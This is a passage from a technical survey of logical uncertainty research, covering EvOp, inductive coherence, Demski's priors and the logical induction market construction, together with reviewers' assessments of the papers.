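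Garrabrant and colleagues leave the problem of matching the best imperfect forecaster to future work. This is a serious limitation, because anyone predicting very long computations is likely to have a list of rough methods and no reason to think that any of them gives the true probabilities.

### How slowly EvOp learns

The paper also bounds how long EvOp takes for a finite list of forecasters that never abstain and never stop disagreeing with the optimal one. Let g(n) be a step by which the verdict on question n has arrived, and h(n) a step by which the forecasters will have disagreed again after step n. Each comparison may require waiting for g and then for h. The number of comparisons needed to reduce the chance of failure to p grows in proportion to log(1/p).

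In the coin example, every comparison multiplies the number of steps by ten. For the three forecasters above, with ε = 1/2, the formula in Garrabrant and colleagues' appendix guarantees convergence with 99% probability only after about 7,000 coins. By then EvOp would have made more than 10^6,900 predictions.

Longer delays are far worse. If the verdict on question n arrives at step 10^n, the first comparison ends at step 10, the second around step 10^10, and the third around step 10^(10^10). The paper says even "weak" is too generous a word for its bounds. If some verdicts never arrive, g is infinite and the bound gives no information.

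### From coins to computations

The digits of π don't come from coin flips, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest using Per Martin-Löf's definition of randomness for fixed strings. A string of bits is *algorithmically random* if it has every property that a program can check and that coin flips have with probability 1. Both parts of the proof concern properties of this kind, so EvOp also succeeds on any algorithmically random string.

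One such string is the binary expansion of Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. But no program can predict these digits better than one that always answers 1/2, so EvOp has nothing useful to learn. A slow program can compute the digits of π, however, so they look random only to forecasters that lack the time to compute them.

The authors therefore want a definition of randomness relative to a limited class of forecasters. The obvious candidate requires every property that holds with probability 1 and that some forecaster in the class can check. They argue that EvOp should succeed on such strings, because any forecaster that kept beating the optimal one would have found a way in which the string isn't random. But they had no satisfactory formal definition, so this remains a conjecture. (Irreducible patterns express a similar idea for a single class of sentences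 with one fixed probability.)

The coin example may also have a counterpart in physics simulations. A large simulation might contain many copies of one chaotic subsystem, and larger simulations might contain more. A forecaster could then gamble on that subsystem as the gamblers do on the coins.

EvOp's probabilities also need not be coherent, since it judges forecasters only by their losses.

### Two short open problems

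Garrabrant also posed a simpler version of the delay problem in a forum post, *Concise Open Problem in Logical Uncertainty*. An algorithm M predicts each bit of an infinite string, but it has seen only about ln n of the bits when it predicts the n-th. At the millionth bit, it has seen about 14. M competes with two advisers, one that always assigns probability 2/3 to a bit being 1 and one that always assigns 1/3.

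The score of M, or of an adviser, is the product of the probabilities it gave to the correct bits. M is *bad* on a string if its score divided by one of the advisers' scores tends to zero. Garrabrant conjectured that every M is bad on some string. M could match one adviser by copying it. With two advisers, a string might lead M to settle on 2/3 and then continue with bits that favour 1/3.

Janos Kramer disproved the conjecture by constructing an M that isn't bad on any string. It works in blocks that grow so fast that, during each block, M has all the bits from before the previous block. The first few blocks end near positions 1, 2, 3, 8, 1,097 and 10^476.

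M first predicts 1/3. If it has fallen behind the 1/3 adviser, it predicts slightly more than 1/3 for a block. It chooses the increase so that, even in the worst case, its deficit (measured by the logarithm of the ratio of scores) stays below twice its starting value. Two things can happen:

- If at most 2/5 of the bits in the block are 1s, predictions near 1/3 are much better than 2/3. After the first few such blocks, each is long enough to put M ahead of the 2/3 adviser.
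- If at least 2/5 are 1s, the increase was an improvement on 1/3. The gap between M's deficit and its limit then grows by about a tenth.

If the first case keeps recurring, M is repeatedly ahead of the 2/3 adviser, and its deficit against the 1/3 adviser stays bounded. Otherwise M eventually catches up with the 1/3 adviser, then repeats the procedure starting from 2/3. Neither ratio can tend to zero.

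This is compatible with the coin example, because M only has to avoid falling behind permanently. Its regret can be large infinitely often, as long as M keeps catching up.

The comments on *Concise Open Problem in Logical Uncertainty* extend the construction to any countable list of advisers who each give a constant probability. They also contain an argument that no M can always keep up with two advisers whose probabilities change, one giving 1/2 − 1/(n+3) and the other 1/2 + 1/(n+3). If this is right, it rules out Garrabrant's larger aim of an M that does at least as well as every adviser on any countable list. The two advisers' predictions approach each other, but the gap between their total scores can still grow. EvOp's theorem avoids this difficulty because it guarantees only that individual predictions converge.

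After Kramer's disproof, Garrabrant posed a second problem, without a delay. An algorithm A sees the first n bits of a string and must name a fast program to predict the string, where "fast" means a time limit of n^k steps for some fixed k. If the program exceeds its limit, its prediction counts as 1/2. Program Q *defeats* program P if P's score divided by Q's tends to zero. Garrabrant asked whether a single A can, on every string where at least one fast program is undefeated, name only undefeated programs from some point on.

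A has no limit on its running time, so the difficulty is judging from a finite record which programs will eventually be defeated. Garrabrant said he had a positive answer to a variant in which Q also defeats P if the ratio keeps coming closer to zero but recovers in between, and A has to succeed only if some fast program is undefeated even by rivals that take exponential time. The original problem appears to still be open.

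### The reviewers' judgement

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, collected reviews of this paper from two outside experts and one of its own advisers while deciding whether to fund the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the paper's three authors worked. None of the reviewers considered the paper a major advance.

The first outside reviewer called the impossibility result trivial, though new. With exponentially growing delays, almost all verdicts are missing at any time, so no learner can tell which forecaster to follow. The reviewer also found it close to self-defeating to use infinitely many forecasters and unlimited computing power on a question that arises because computing power is limited.

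This reviewer also found gaps in the proof, including a step that treated a random number of comparisons as fixed. Soares agreed that the proof was lax, and the paper now includes clarifications by his co-author Jessica Taylor. The revised proof still understates the chance of a lucky streak when m is greater than 1. The theorem still holds, because the missing factor grows only like m², while subtracting m from the score reduces the probability exponentially in m.

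The same reviewer asked why anyone needs EvOp if every verdict eventually arrives, since an ordinary learner will then have plenty of data. The coin example shows why that data may not be enough. A learner that counts outcomes in the table finds 90% heads after four coins and 9% after five, because the 11,111 outcomes it has seen by then come from only five independent flips.

The second outside reviewer thought the setting was too general to be useful and said that a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Soares agreed with almost all of this review.

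Open Philanthropy's adviser made what seems the most damaging criticism, that assuming an optimal forecaster amounts to assuming that whatever predicts short computations well will also predict long ones well. Finding such a forecaster is most of the problem, and EvOp can only identify one that is already on its list of forecasters.

Soares argued that the result is small but less trivial than the first reviewer thought, because EvOp succeeds in the coin example, where standard methods fail. He was mainly interested in combining EvOp with the method from a companion paper, *Inductive Coherence*, which respects logical relations between sentences but doesn't learn statistical patterns. The simplest methods for these two goals turned out to be incompatible, and trying to reconcile them led to logical induction.

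## What can be asked of a predictor when some sentences are never settled?

The guarantees for A_{L,T} and EvOp cover only questions that are eventually settled. Independent sentences never are, and no program can pick them all out beforehand. Before we can ask a predictor to do well on classes that contain them, we have to decide what counts as doing well on a sentence that is never settled.

### The Benford test with gaps

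In *Benford Test with Gaps*, Garrabrant considers classes of sentences that look as if each was randomly made provable with probability p, refutable with probability q, or independent with probability 1 − p − q. He calls such a class a (p, q)-irreducible pattern if a program can quickly recognise its members and no fast test can distinguish their outcomes from such random draws. He deliberately leaves the exact definition open, requiring only that the class almost surely qualify if a prover actually chose the outcomes at random.

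A predictor M passes the *Benford test with gaps* if, on every such pattern, the distance between its probabilities and the interval from p to 1 − q shrinks to zero. Suppose half the sentences in a class are provable, 30% are refutable and 20% are independent. M's probabilities must approach the interval from 0.5 to 0.7. The lower end is the share of true sentences if every independent sentence is false, and the upper end is the share if they are all true. All three conventions for scoring missing verdicts give a number in this interval: 0.5 if they count as false, 0.6 if they count as one half, and 0.625 if we leave them out. If a class has no independent sentences, the interval is the single point p, and the test reduces to the generalised Benford test.

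Garrabrant proves that no predictor can meet the stricter demand of giving a single number, p/(p + q), for the other classes too. This number is the share of provable sentences among those that have a verdict. It would be the fair price of a $1 ticket if the seller refunded the price whenever the sentence turned out to be independent.

### Why the stricter demand is impossible

In a class where each sentence φ_n is provable, refutable or independent with probability 1/3 each, the stricter demand is that M's probabilities approach (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. Making finitely many of the independent sentences provable doesn't change this, because it doesn't affect the long-run frequencies.

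Now replace φ_n with the sentence "φ_n, or M gives a probability below 3/5 at least n times", where we count M's answers on the new class. (A standard technique lets a sentence refer to a program that will later have to assess it.) If M does go below 3/5 that often, a record of its runs proves the new sentence. Assume for the moment that the extra clause affects only the independent sentences. There are two cases:

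- M goes below 3/5 only finitely often, say k times. The clause is then true only for n up to k, so at most k independent sentences become provable and the rest stay independent. Apart from these exceptions the class still consists of three equal thirds, so M must approach 1/2. But then M is below 3/5 from some point on, which is infinitely often.
- M goes below 3/5 infinitely often. The clause is then true for every n, so all the independent sentences become provable. Two thirds of the class is now provable and one third refutable, so M must approach 2/3. But then M is above 3/5 from some point on, so it goes below 3/5 only finitely often.

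Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no M meets the demand.

The post attaches the clause to every sentence, which causes two problems. In the second case, the refutable sentences also become provable, so M would have to approach 1, not 2/3 as the post says, but the contradiction remains. In the first case, a refutable φ_n with the clause attached stays refutable only if the axioms can prove that M does not go below 3/5 n times, and they may be too weak for that. The argument works if only the independent sentences get the clause, but their wording would then reveal which ones they are. It is therefore better to treat the clause as a rule for a random prover, which leaves a third of the sentences open but proves the n-th sentence, if it is one of these, once M has gone below 3/5 n times.

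This trick does not stop a predictor from staying in the interval from p to 1 − q. A predictor that always answers 2/3 never goes below 3/5, so the open sentences stay open, and 2/3 is the upper end of the permitted interval. But the same predictor fails on a mirror-image class, where the prover *refutes* the n-th sentence, if it is open, once M has gone above 2/5 n times. All the open sentences are then refuted, and the only acceptable limit is 1/3. No fixed choice of a point in the interval works for both classes, so a predictor would have to track how its own answers affect the record. Garrabrant knew of no algorithm that passes the test with gaps.

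### Probabilities after unlimited proof search

An older approach is to work out what probabilities a reasoner should have after searching for proofs forever. The only open question is then which probabilities to give the independent sentences.

Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) assigns probabilities to sentences by generating random theories. A random grammar produces sentences one at a time, favouring short ones. We keep each sentence unless it contradicts those we have already kept, and continue forever. The probability of φ is the chance that we eventually keep it. Theorems never contradict a consistent set, so they are all eventually kept and have probability 1. An independent φ is kept if something that implies it comes up before anything that implies its negation. In a paper for MIRI, Hahn restates the process with a weight of 2^(−L) for a sentence of length L. If φ and "not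 φ" were the only sentences that mattered, φ would come up first with probability 2/3, because it is one symbol shorter and so has twice the weight.

No program can run this process exactly, since no program can always recognise a contradiction. Demski approximates it by generating many samples, spending t steps on each search for contradictions and increasing t after every sample. The share of samples that contain φ converges to φ's probability. If φ has a proof too long for the current search, the program treats φ like an independent sentence. The probability of "every number has property S" will then tend to rise as more instances turn out to be true, but Demski concedes that no number of instances makes it approach 1.

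In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues want such generalisations to be learnable. They adopt Gaifman's condition that the probability of "every number has property S" must be the limit, as n grows, of the probabilities of "all numbers up to n have property S". They would also like every sentence that is true in some model to have a probability above zero, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. The two requirements conflict, so they weaken the second and show that probabilities meeting all their remaining criteria exist.

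The conflict arises in PA. If PA is consistent, it proves for each number that the number doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction. Gaifman's condition therefore gives "PA is consistent" probability 1 and its negation probability 0, although the negation is true in some models of PA. Repeating the argument one quantifier at a time shows that every arithmetical sentence gets probability 1 if it is true of the ordinary whole numbers and 0 if it is false. So in arithmetic the condition removes all uncertainty, even about independent sentences. No program can approximate the resulting probabilities, a limitation Demski mentions in a reply to Laurent in *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning* (2013), a mailing-list discussion.

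Demski's own distribution also handles frequencies badly. *Results from MIRI's December Workshop* considers a property Q known to hold for exactly 90% of the numbers up to 10^100. We would expect a particular Q(n) to have probability 0.9, but Demski's process gives it about 0.5, because Q(n) and its negation are about equally likely to come up while both are still consistent with the sentences kept so far. If the process settled one number after another by a fair coin, it would use up the permitted 10% of failures after about a fifth of the numbers, and Q would then have to hold for all the others. The average would still be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9, but the numbers that come up early, those with short names, would get 0.5. According to Hahn, Hutter's distribution has the same fault.

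### Inductive coherence

A coherent limit says nothing about the probability of a sentence that the search has not yet settled. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, therefore add conditions on the way to the limit. (They first called the property *uniform coherence*.) Let M_n(φ) be the probability that a program M gives φ at stage n, where later stages allow more computing. A sequence of sentences is *quickly computable* if some program lists it in order and reaches the n-th sentence in time at most polynomial in n. M is *inductively coherent* if:

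1. M_n of a fixed contradiction tends to 0.
2. M_n(φ_n) converges for every quickly computable chain, meaning a sequence in which each φ_n provably implies φ_(n+1).
3. M_n(φ_n) + M_n(ψ_n) + M_n(χ_n) tends to 1 for any three quickly computable sequences such that, for every n, exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is provably true.

The third condition requires the axioms to prove only that one of the three sentences holds, not which one. The three sentences might be "program n prints an odd number and stops", "program n prints an even number and stops" and "program n does neither". M's probabilities for them must eventually add up to about 1, even if M has no time to run the programs.

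If every φ_n is a theorem, we can apply the third condition to φ_n and two copies of the contradiction. The contradiction's probability tends to 0, so M_n(φ_n) tends to 1, however long the proofs are. An example is the earlier family of sentences "these axioms yield no contradiction by a proof of length at most m", with m = 2^(2^n). If the axioms are consistent, M must give these sentences probabilities near 1 long before a search could find their proofs.

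The conditions also constrain sentences that no search will settle. Start with PA and build a series of theories, each adding to the previous one the axiom that the previous one is consistent. Let φ_n be the sentence "the n-th theory is consistent but the next one is not". If all the theories are consistent, every φ_n is independent of PA, and no two of them can both be true. The conditions then require M_n(φ_n) to tend to 0. Let ψ_n be "at least one of φ_1, …, φ_n is true". These sentences form a chain, each implying the next, so M_n(ψ_n) converges to some number r, and M_n(ψ_(n−1)) converges to the same number. Exactly one of ψ_(n−1), φ_n and "not ψ_n" is true, so their probabilities must sum to 1 in the limit. The first and third approach r and 1 − r, so M_n(φ_n) must approach 0.

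A sequence that repeats the same sentence forever is quickly computable and is also a chain, so the second condition makes the probability of every sentence converge, and the third makes the limits coherent. Inductive coherence also sets a common deadline, measured in stages, for a whole sequence, whereas coherence in the limit alone would allow M any amount of time on each sentence.

### Sampling programs instead of sentences

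The paper also shows that an inductively coherent M exists, by modifying Demski's process. Benja Fallenstein did most of the work on the first proof, which is in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. The modified process draws random programs instead of random sentences. It keeps all the sentences a program prints, possibly infinitely many, if together they are consistent with what it has kept so far. At stage n, the computable version draws 2^n programs, runs each for 2^n steps, and searches proofs of length up to 2^n for contradictions.

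Suppose a 20-bit program prints a sequence of theorems. Each draw produces this program with probability 2^(−20), so about 4.8 million draws give a 99% chance of getting it at least once. Stage 23 makes 8.4 million draws. Since the program prints only theorems, its output can conflict only with sentences that already contradict the axioms. Finitely many proofs are enough to identify any such sentences from the earlier draws. Once the stages are long enough to find those proofs, M keeps the program's output and gives each new theorem a high probability.

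Drawing a single sentence such as "everything this program prints is true" would not have the same effect. *Why the Modified Demski Prior is better than the original* points out that the original process might first draw "not everything this program prints is true". That sentence can be consistent even if every sentence the program prints is a theorem, because some models of PA contain extra numbers beyond the ordinary ones, and the false sentence could be at a position numbered by one of them.

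### Frequencies and the stopping rule

Inductive coherence doesn't determine the probabilities of unpredictable sentences. For the 10^n-th digit of π, it requires the probabilities of the ten possible values to add up to 1 in the long run. A predictor could meet this requirement by giving 0.91 to the digit 0 and 0.01 to each of the others. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge the gap with a similar example, in which a computation returns 1 on a tenth of its inputs and no fast program can identify those inputs. They have no reason to expect an inductively coherent predictor to settle on a probability of 1/10.

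A_{L,T} does learn such frequencies, but its stopping rule seemed to get in the way of coherence. Suppose every φ_n is provable or refutable, half of them are provable, and the truth values look random. Suppose also that every χ_n is independent and has no connection with φ_n. Exactly one of these three sentences is true for each n:

| Sentence | Verdicts | Frequency under the stopping rule | Interval in the test with gaps |
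|---|---|---|---|
| φ_n and χ_n | refuted if φ_n is false, otherwise none | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| φ_n and not χ_n | refuted if φ_n is false, otherwise none | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| not φ_n | always settled | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the first two classes, the prover can return only refutations, and the rule stops permanently at the first provable φ_n. The learned frequencies add up to 0.5, but the third condition of inductive coherence requires a sum of 1. Leaving out the independent sentences, as p/(p + q) does, gives the same three numbers, so the stricter demand conflicts with coherence here even without any trick. The test with gaps is compatible with coherence, because a predictor could satisfy both by answering 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

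With logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues later combined learned frequencies with a coherent limit.

### Is the guarantee worth having?

Open Philanthropy also collected reviews of *Inductive Coherence* from two outside experts and one of its own advisers. The first outside reviewer thought the theorems seemed correct but weren't particularly interesting. This reviewer asked why anyone should care about chains of sentences in the second condition, when convergence for single sentences would seem to be enough. The argument about the series of theories partly answers this question, because it needs the full condition.

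The same reviewer objected that the algorithm's running time is doubly exponential in n, and guessed that any alternative would be similarly slow. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, stage 10 already involves about 10^1,740 possible proofs. Soares replied that he wasn't looking for practical algorithms, and that he counted a doubly exponential one as progress because the existing ideal methods of induction are uncomputable. This is a fair defence of an existence proof, but a less convincing defence of the paper's stated purpose, which is to give reasonable probabilities to claims about computations that are too large to run. For most such claims, running the computation would take far less time than reaching a stage at which M's probabilities are informative.

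A further objection was that someone who stops at stage n can't find out how close M_n(φ) is to its limit. The reviewer strongly suspected that this problem is undecidable, and a short argument confirms it. Suppose a program could decide whether M_n(φ) is within 1/4 of its limit. For any sentence φ, we could run M until the program confirmed that M_n(φ) was this close, then label φ "likely" if M_n(φ) was above 1/2 and "unlikely" otherwise. This procedure would label every theorem "likely" and every refutable sentence "unlikely". Now let δ be the sentence "this procedure labels δ unlikely". If the procedure labels δ "unlikely", the record of its run proves δ, so the label should have been "likely". If it labels δ "likely", the record refutes δ, so the label should have been "unlikely". Therefore no such program exists.

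The argument applies to every computable M with a coherent limit, so the fault isn't specific to this paper. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes a later construction, the Eisenstat prior, for which one can say how long a computation must run to give a good approximation. If one can say this for any desired accuracy, then by the same argument the prior isn't fully coherent over PA.

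For a sentence that a larger budget would settle, however, a predictor should be judged by whether its early probabilities are good, not by how close they are to the limit. The limit for "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7" is 0 or 1, and the sensible early answer, 1/10, is far from 1. The adviser's criticism is more damaging here, because inductive coherence doesn't constrain the probabilities at any fixed stage. It allows M to be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing.

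Closeness does matter for independent sentences, but the first reviewer doubted that their limits correspond to any useful kind of uncertainty. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* gives some support to this doubt. It sketches an argument that the modified process is worse than Solomonoff induction at learning from observations, which the axioms don't settle either. The proof has a hole, which the post acknowledges.

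The second outside reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new algorithm gives sensible probabilities and older ones don't. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness and offered one. PA has infinitely many axioms of induction, and Demski's original process gives probability zero to all of them being true together, because it treats them independently. The modified process gives this a positive probability, since a short program can print the whole list.

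The first reviewer also saw no obvious way to include prior beliefs. We could add a belief to the axioms before sampling starts, or build the distribution first and then condition on the belief, but *The Two-Update Problem, Part 2* notes that these generally give different results. Suppose Demski's process draws with equal probability from A, "not A", B, "not B" and "A implies not B". If B is an axiom from the start, the first informative draw is A, "not A" or "A implies not B". Only drawing A makes A true, so A has probability 1/3. If we condition on B afterwards instead, A has probability 16/53, or about 0.30.

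Neither method covers partial belief, such as 80% confidence in a conjecture. Hutter and colleagues give a method that does. They work out when probabilities assigned to some sentences can be extended coherently to all the others, and choose the extension that adds the least information. But the method can accommodate 80% confidence in a conjecture only if the conjecture is independent. If the conjecture has a proof or a refutation, even one nobody has found, no coherent extension exists.

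## How does logical induction value bets on undecided sentences?

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues replace coherence with a weaker requirement. They treat a predictor's probabilities as prices at which anyone can bet, and require that nobody with limited computing time can make unlimited gains at limited risk.

Many of the bets are on sentences that the prover hasn't settled, and some are on sentences that it will never settle. To apply the demand, we need to know what a bet is worth while its sentence is unsettled.

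### Prices, traders and a prover

The predictor is a *market*, a program that gives every sentence φ a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 on each day n. At a price of 0.40, anyone can buy or sell a share in φ for 40 cents. The share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Someone who sells a share without owning one receives 40 cents and owes $1 if φ is true. The prover is a *deductive process*, which has published a finite list D_n of sentences by day n and never withdraws any of them.

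A *trader* is a program that writes an order each day, such as "buy three shares in φ and sell two in ψ". The quantities can depend on all the prices so far, including today's. The trader must write its order for day n in time polynomial in n. With a limit of n² steps, for example, it can take up to a million steps on day 1,000.

### What an open bet is worth

To value a trader's holdings, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every *world*, meaning every way of labelling all sentences true or false. A world is consistent with D_n if it follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every published sentence true. Like Hintikka's impossible worlds, it can break the laws of arithmetic. For example, the same digit of π is both a 3 and a 7 in some consistent world until the prover publishes something that rules this out.

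Suppose a trader buys one share in an undecided sentence for $0.40. The share gains $0.60 in the worlds where the sentence is true and loses $0.40 in the others. Both values count until the prover settles the sentence, so a trader that may lose at most $1 can hold at most 2.5 such shares (2.5 × $0.40 = $1). A proof of the sentence rules out the worlds where the share loses money, and the trader can then take new risks.

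In the paper's larger example, a trader buys four shares in "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one in Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, for a net cost of $2.47. Before the prover has published anything, the order is worth +$1.53, +$0.53, −$5.47 or −$6.47, depending on the world. Once the prover publishes "1 + 1 = 2", only the first two values remain possible. The trader has gained at least 53 cents, although Goldbach's conjecture is still undecided.

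A trader *exploits* the market if the trader's possible worth, taken over all days n and all worlds consistent with D_n, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Under this definition, a trader's losses must stay limited in every world that is still consistent, but its gains only have to grow in some of them. A trader can therefore exploit a market through open bets, even if it never collects the winnings.

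We could instead give every undecided sentence one provisional truth value, as in the scoring conventions that count it as false or as one half. The results are quite different:

| Holding | Undecided counts as false | Undecided counts as one half | Every consistent world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought φ at 0.40 | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.40 or +0.60 |
| Sold φ at 0.40 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.60 or +0.40 |
| Bought φ at 0.40 and "not φ" at 0.50 | −0.90 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

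Counting undecided sentences as false would reward traders for selling theorems with long proofs. Suppose that φ_n is a theorem whose proof appears on day 10^n, and that a trader sells one share in φ_n at $0.40 on each day n. After 1,000 days, the prover has published three of the proofs. The trader has lost 60 cents on each of those theorems and appears to have gained 40 cents on each of the other 997, for a total profit of $397. To prevent this apparent profit, the market would have to push the prices of these theorems towards 0. But all 1,000 sentences are theorems, so the trader will eventually lose $600. Valuing the trader's holdings in every world includes that loss from the start. The loss grows by 60 cents a day without limit, so the trader doesn't exploit the market.

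Counting undecided sentences as one half would push all their prices to 0.50, including the prices of the ten sentences that each give a different value for the same digit of π.

The last row of the table shows another advantage of using every world. One of φ and "not φ" is true in each world, so a trader that buys both for a total of 90 cents gains 10 cents immediately. The gain doesn't depend on which one is true or on what φ means.

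### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm simulates a growing list of traders and finds prices that the traders, taken together, can't profit from.

First, the algorithm runs copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Suppose the copy with a $1 budget holds two shares that it bought at $0.40 each, so it has $0.20 left in its worst world. It then orders three shares in an unrelated undecided sentence, also at $0.40, on which it could lose $1.20. The algorithm scales the order down to a sixth, or half a share, so that the copy's worst possible total loss is exactly $1, and ignores its later orders. If a trader's losses are limited, some copy of it has a large enough budget never to reach its limit.

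Next, the algorithm combines all the copies into one firm. It multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b), and trader k joins on day k. The firm can never lose more than $2, because the weighted budgets add up to 2. If any trader exploits the market, one of its copies has possible gains that grow without limit. The firm receives a fixed fraction of these gains and can lose at most $2 on everything else, so it exploits the market too. The algorithm therefore only has to stop the firm from exploiting the market.

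The algorithm looks for prices at which the firm's total order is zero. Suppose the firm contains two traders. The first has weight 1/4 and orders 0.8 − p shares of φ when the price is p. The second has weight 1/8 and orders 0.2 − p shares. (A negative order is a sale.) At p = 0.6, after weighting, the first buys 0.05 shares and the second sells 0.05, so the algorithm sets the price at 0.6. If the second trader runs out of money, the price moves to 0.8.

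With many sentences, the algorithm relies on Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which says that a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves some point unmoved. The map takes a list of prices and adds to each price the number of shares the firm would order, cutting the result off at 0 and 1. At a fixed point, the firm orders nothing, except perhaps to buy at $1 or sell at $0, and neither trade can make a profit. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the order on day n gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. These gains add up to at most $1 over all days, so the firm doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any trader.

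The theorem requires each order to change continuously with the prices. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.50". A trader that bought one share whenever the price was below 0.50 and sold one otherwise would make a profit at any price. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must order nothing at some price in between. As n grows, a logical inductor's prices for such sentences approach 0.50, or p if the sentences use another threshold p.

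### What the prices learn

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, explains informally why the criterion leads to good predictions. If a polynomial-time method can find a pattern that the prices don't reflect, a trader can use the method to make money. The theorems turn this into definite guarantees, assuming that the axioms are consistent and that the prover eventually rules out exactly the worlds that contradict them.

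The price of every sentence converges. Suppose the price of φ fell below 0.30 and rose above 0.50 infinitely often. A trader could buy a share each time the price was low and sell it when the price was high, never holding more than one. It would make 20 cents each time and never have more than 30 cents at risk, whether or not anyone ever settled φ.

The limits are also coherent. If the axioms proved φ but its price stayed at 0.90, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy one share a day, gaining 10 cents on each. Similar traders make probabilities add up over mutually exclusive cases.

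Coherence in the limit barely constrains early prices, so the theorem on sequences matters more for a limited prover. If a quickly computable sequence consists entirely of theorems, P_n(φ_n) tends to 1, however slowly the proofs appear. Otherwise a trader could buy a share whenever the price was below some threshold, such as 0.90, wait for the proof, and then buy again at the next low price. By a similar theorem, the prices of mutually exclusive and exhaustive sentences add up to about 1 on day n, even if the prover takes much longer to find out which is true. Logical inductors therefore meet all three conditions of inductive coherence.

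They also learn frequencies, which inductive coherence doesn't guarantee. Let φ_1, φ_2, … be a quickly computable sequence in which every sentence is provable or refutable. A *weighting* gives each sentence a number between 0 and 1, with an infinite total, so it selects part of the sequence. The sequence is *pseudorandom* with frequency p if the weighted share of true sentences tends to p for every weighting that a polynomial-time program can express as a continuous formula in the market's prices. For such a sequence, P_n(φ_n) tends to p. If the digits of π at enormous positions are pseudorandom in this sense, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.10. (The corresponding assumption about 3↑^n 3 gives the Benford sentences 0.301.)

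If the price kept returning to 0.07 when p was 0.10, a trader could buy at those times and gain about 3 cents per share on average. In the proof, the trader never holds more than one open share in total. Any holding in an independent sentence would count against that limit forever, and enough of them would stop the trader from buying, so the proof works only if every sentence is eventually decided.

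### Sentences that are never settled

For an independent sentence φ, the limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. It can't be 0, because a trader starting with $1 could then make its possible worth grow without limit. The trader buys one share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, another below 1/8 and so on. By the time the price is below 1/2^20, or about one in a million, the trader has 20 shares and has spent less than $1. Since φ is never refuted, there is always a consistent world in which these shares are worth $20.

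None of these shares ever pays out. If undecided sentences counted as false, the trader would have lost its money, and nothing would stop the price from falling to 0.

The theorem also has a quantitative version. If the axioms don't refute φ, its limiting price is at least C × 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, and C is a constant that depends on the market. Adding ten bits to K lowers this floor by a factor of about a thousand. The criterion doesn't determine how far above the floor the price settles.

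The limiting price of an independent sentence ψ isn't 0, so we can add ψ to the axioms by conditioning on it. We divide the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ, capping the result at 1. The new prices form a logical inductor for the axioms plus ψ.

### What the theorems don't guarantee

The algorithm is far too slow to use. If the firm trades in 100 unrelated sentences, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations of truth values to check for each list of prices. Even with prices limited to whole cents, there are about 10^200 lists. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors aren't meant for practical use and compare them with Solomonoff induction, which no program can compute.

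This also weakens the claim that the market gets ahead of the prover. The theorems measure time in days, and computing the market's prices for day n may take much longer than the prover needs to reach day n. An ordinary proof search with the same computing time might settle many of the sentences outright. Still, the theorem about sequences holds however fast the proofs grow. For any fixed running time of the market, some sequences of theorems have proofs that take even longer, and the market does get ahead of the prover on those.

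On any particular day, however, the prices can be useless. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its prices on any finite number of days, for example by setting every price to 0 on day 23. We also can't compute how long to wait for a price to come close to its limit, because this is impossible for any computable predictor with coherent limits.

The criterion prevents some prices from converging quickly. Suppose the proof of each theorem φ_n appears on day 10^n, and until then the prover publishes nothing that connects these theorems. If the price of φ_n on day n were 1 − 1/n², a trader could sell one share of φ_n on each day n and never lose more than $1.65 in total. On day 1,000 it would have 997 open sales, and in the world where all 997 sentences are false it would be about $995 ahead. This gain grows without limit, so the trader would exploit the market. For such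 sequences, the shortfalls 1 − P_n(φ_n) must therefore add up to infinity. This seems an unwelcome effect of counting gains in worlds that the prover will later rule out, since it penalises a market for becoming confident in true sentences too quickly.

### Calibration when verdicts come late

A predictor is well calibrated if about 80% of the sentences to which it gives probability 0.80 are true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a limited form of calibration for sentences that can be proved or disproved. Over the days when P_n(φ_n) is near 0.80, if the running share of φ_n that are true converges, it converges to a value near 0.80. If the share doesn't converge, it still comes close to 0.80 infinitely often, but it can be far away in between.

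The second case occurs in a version of the repeated coin in which each cluster of sentences repeats one claim, that a particular remote digit of π is even. If these digits are hard to predict, the market's prices correctly approach 0.50, but the share of true sentences so far still swings depending on whether the latest cluster is true.

The rule for open bets prevents traders from profiting from these swings. A trader that can lose at most $1 can hold only two open shares bought at $0.50, whether the current cluster has ten sentences or ten thousand. Buying shares in different sentences from the cluster doesn't spread the risk, because in some world they are all false.

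The market's average error tends to zero on selections with good feedback. These are sparse selections, like EvOp's, in which a program can work out the verdict on each chosen sentence before the market prices the next.

### Does the market price truth or provability?

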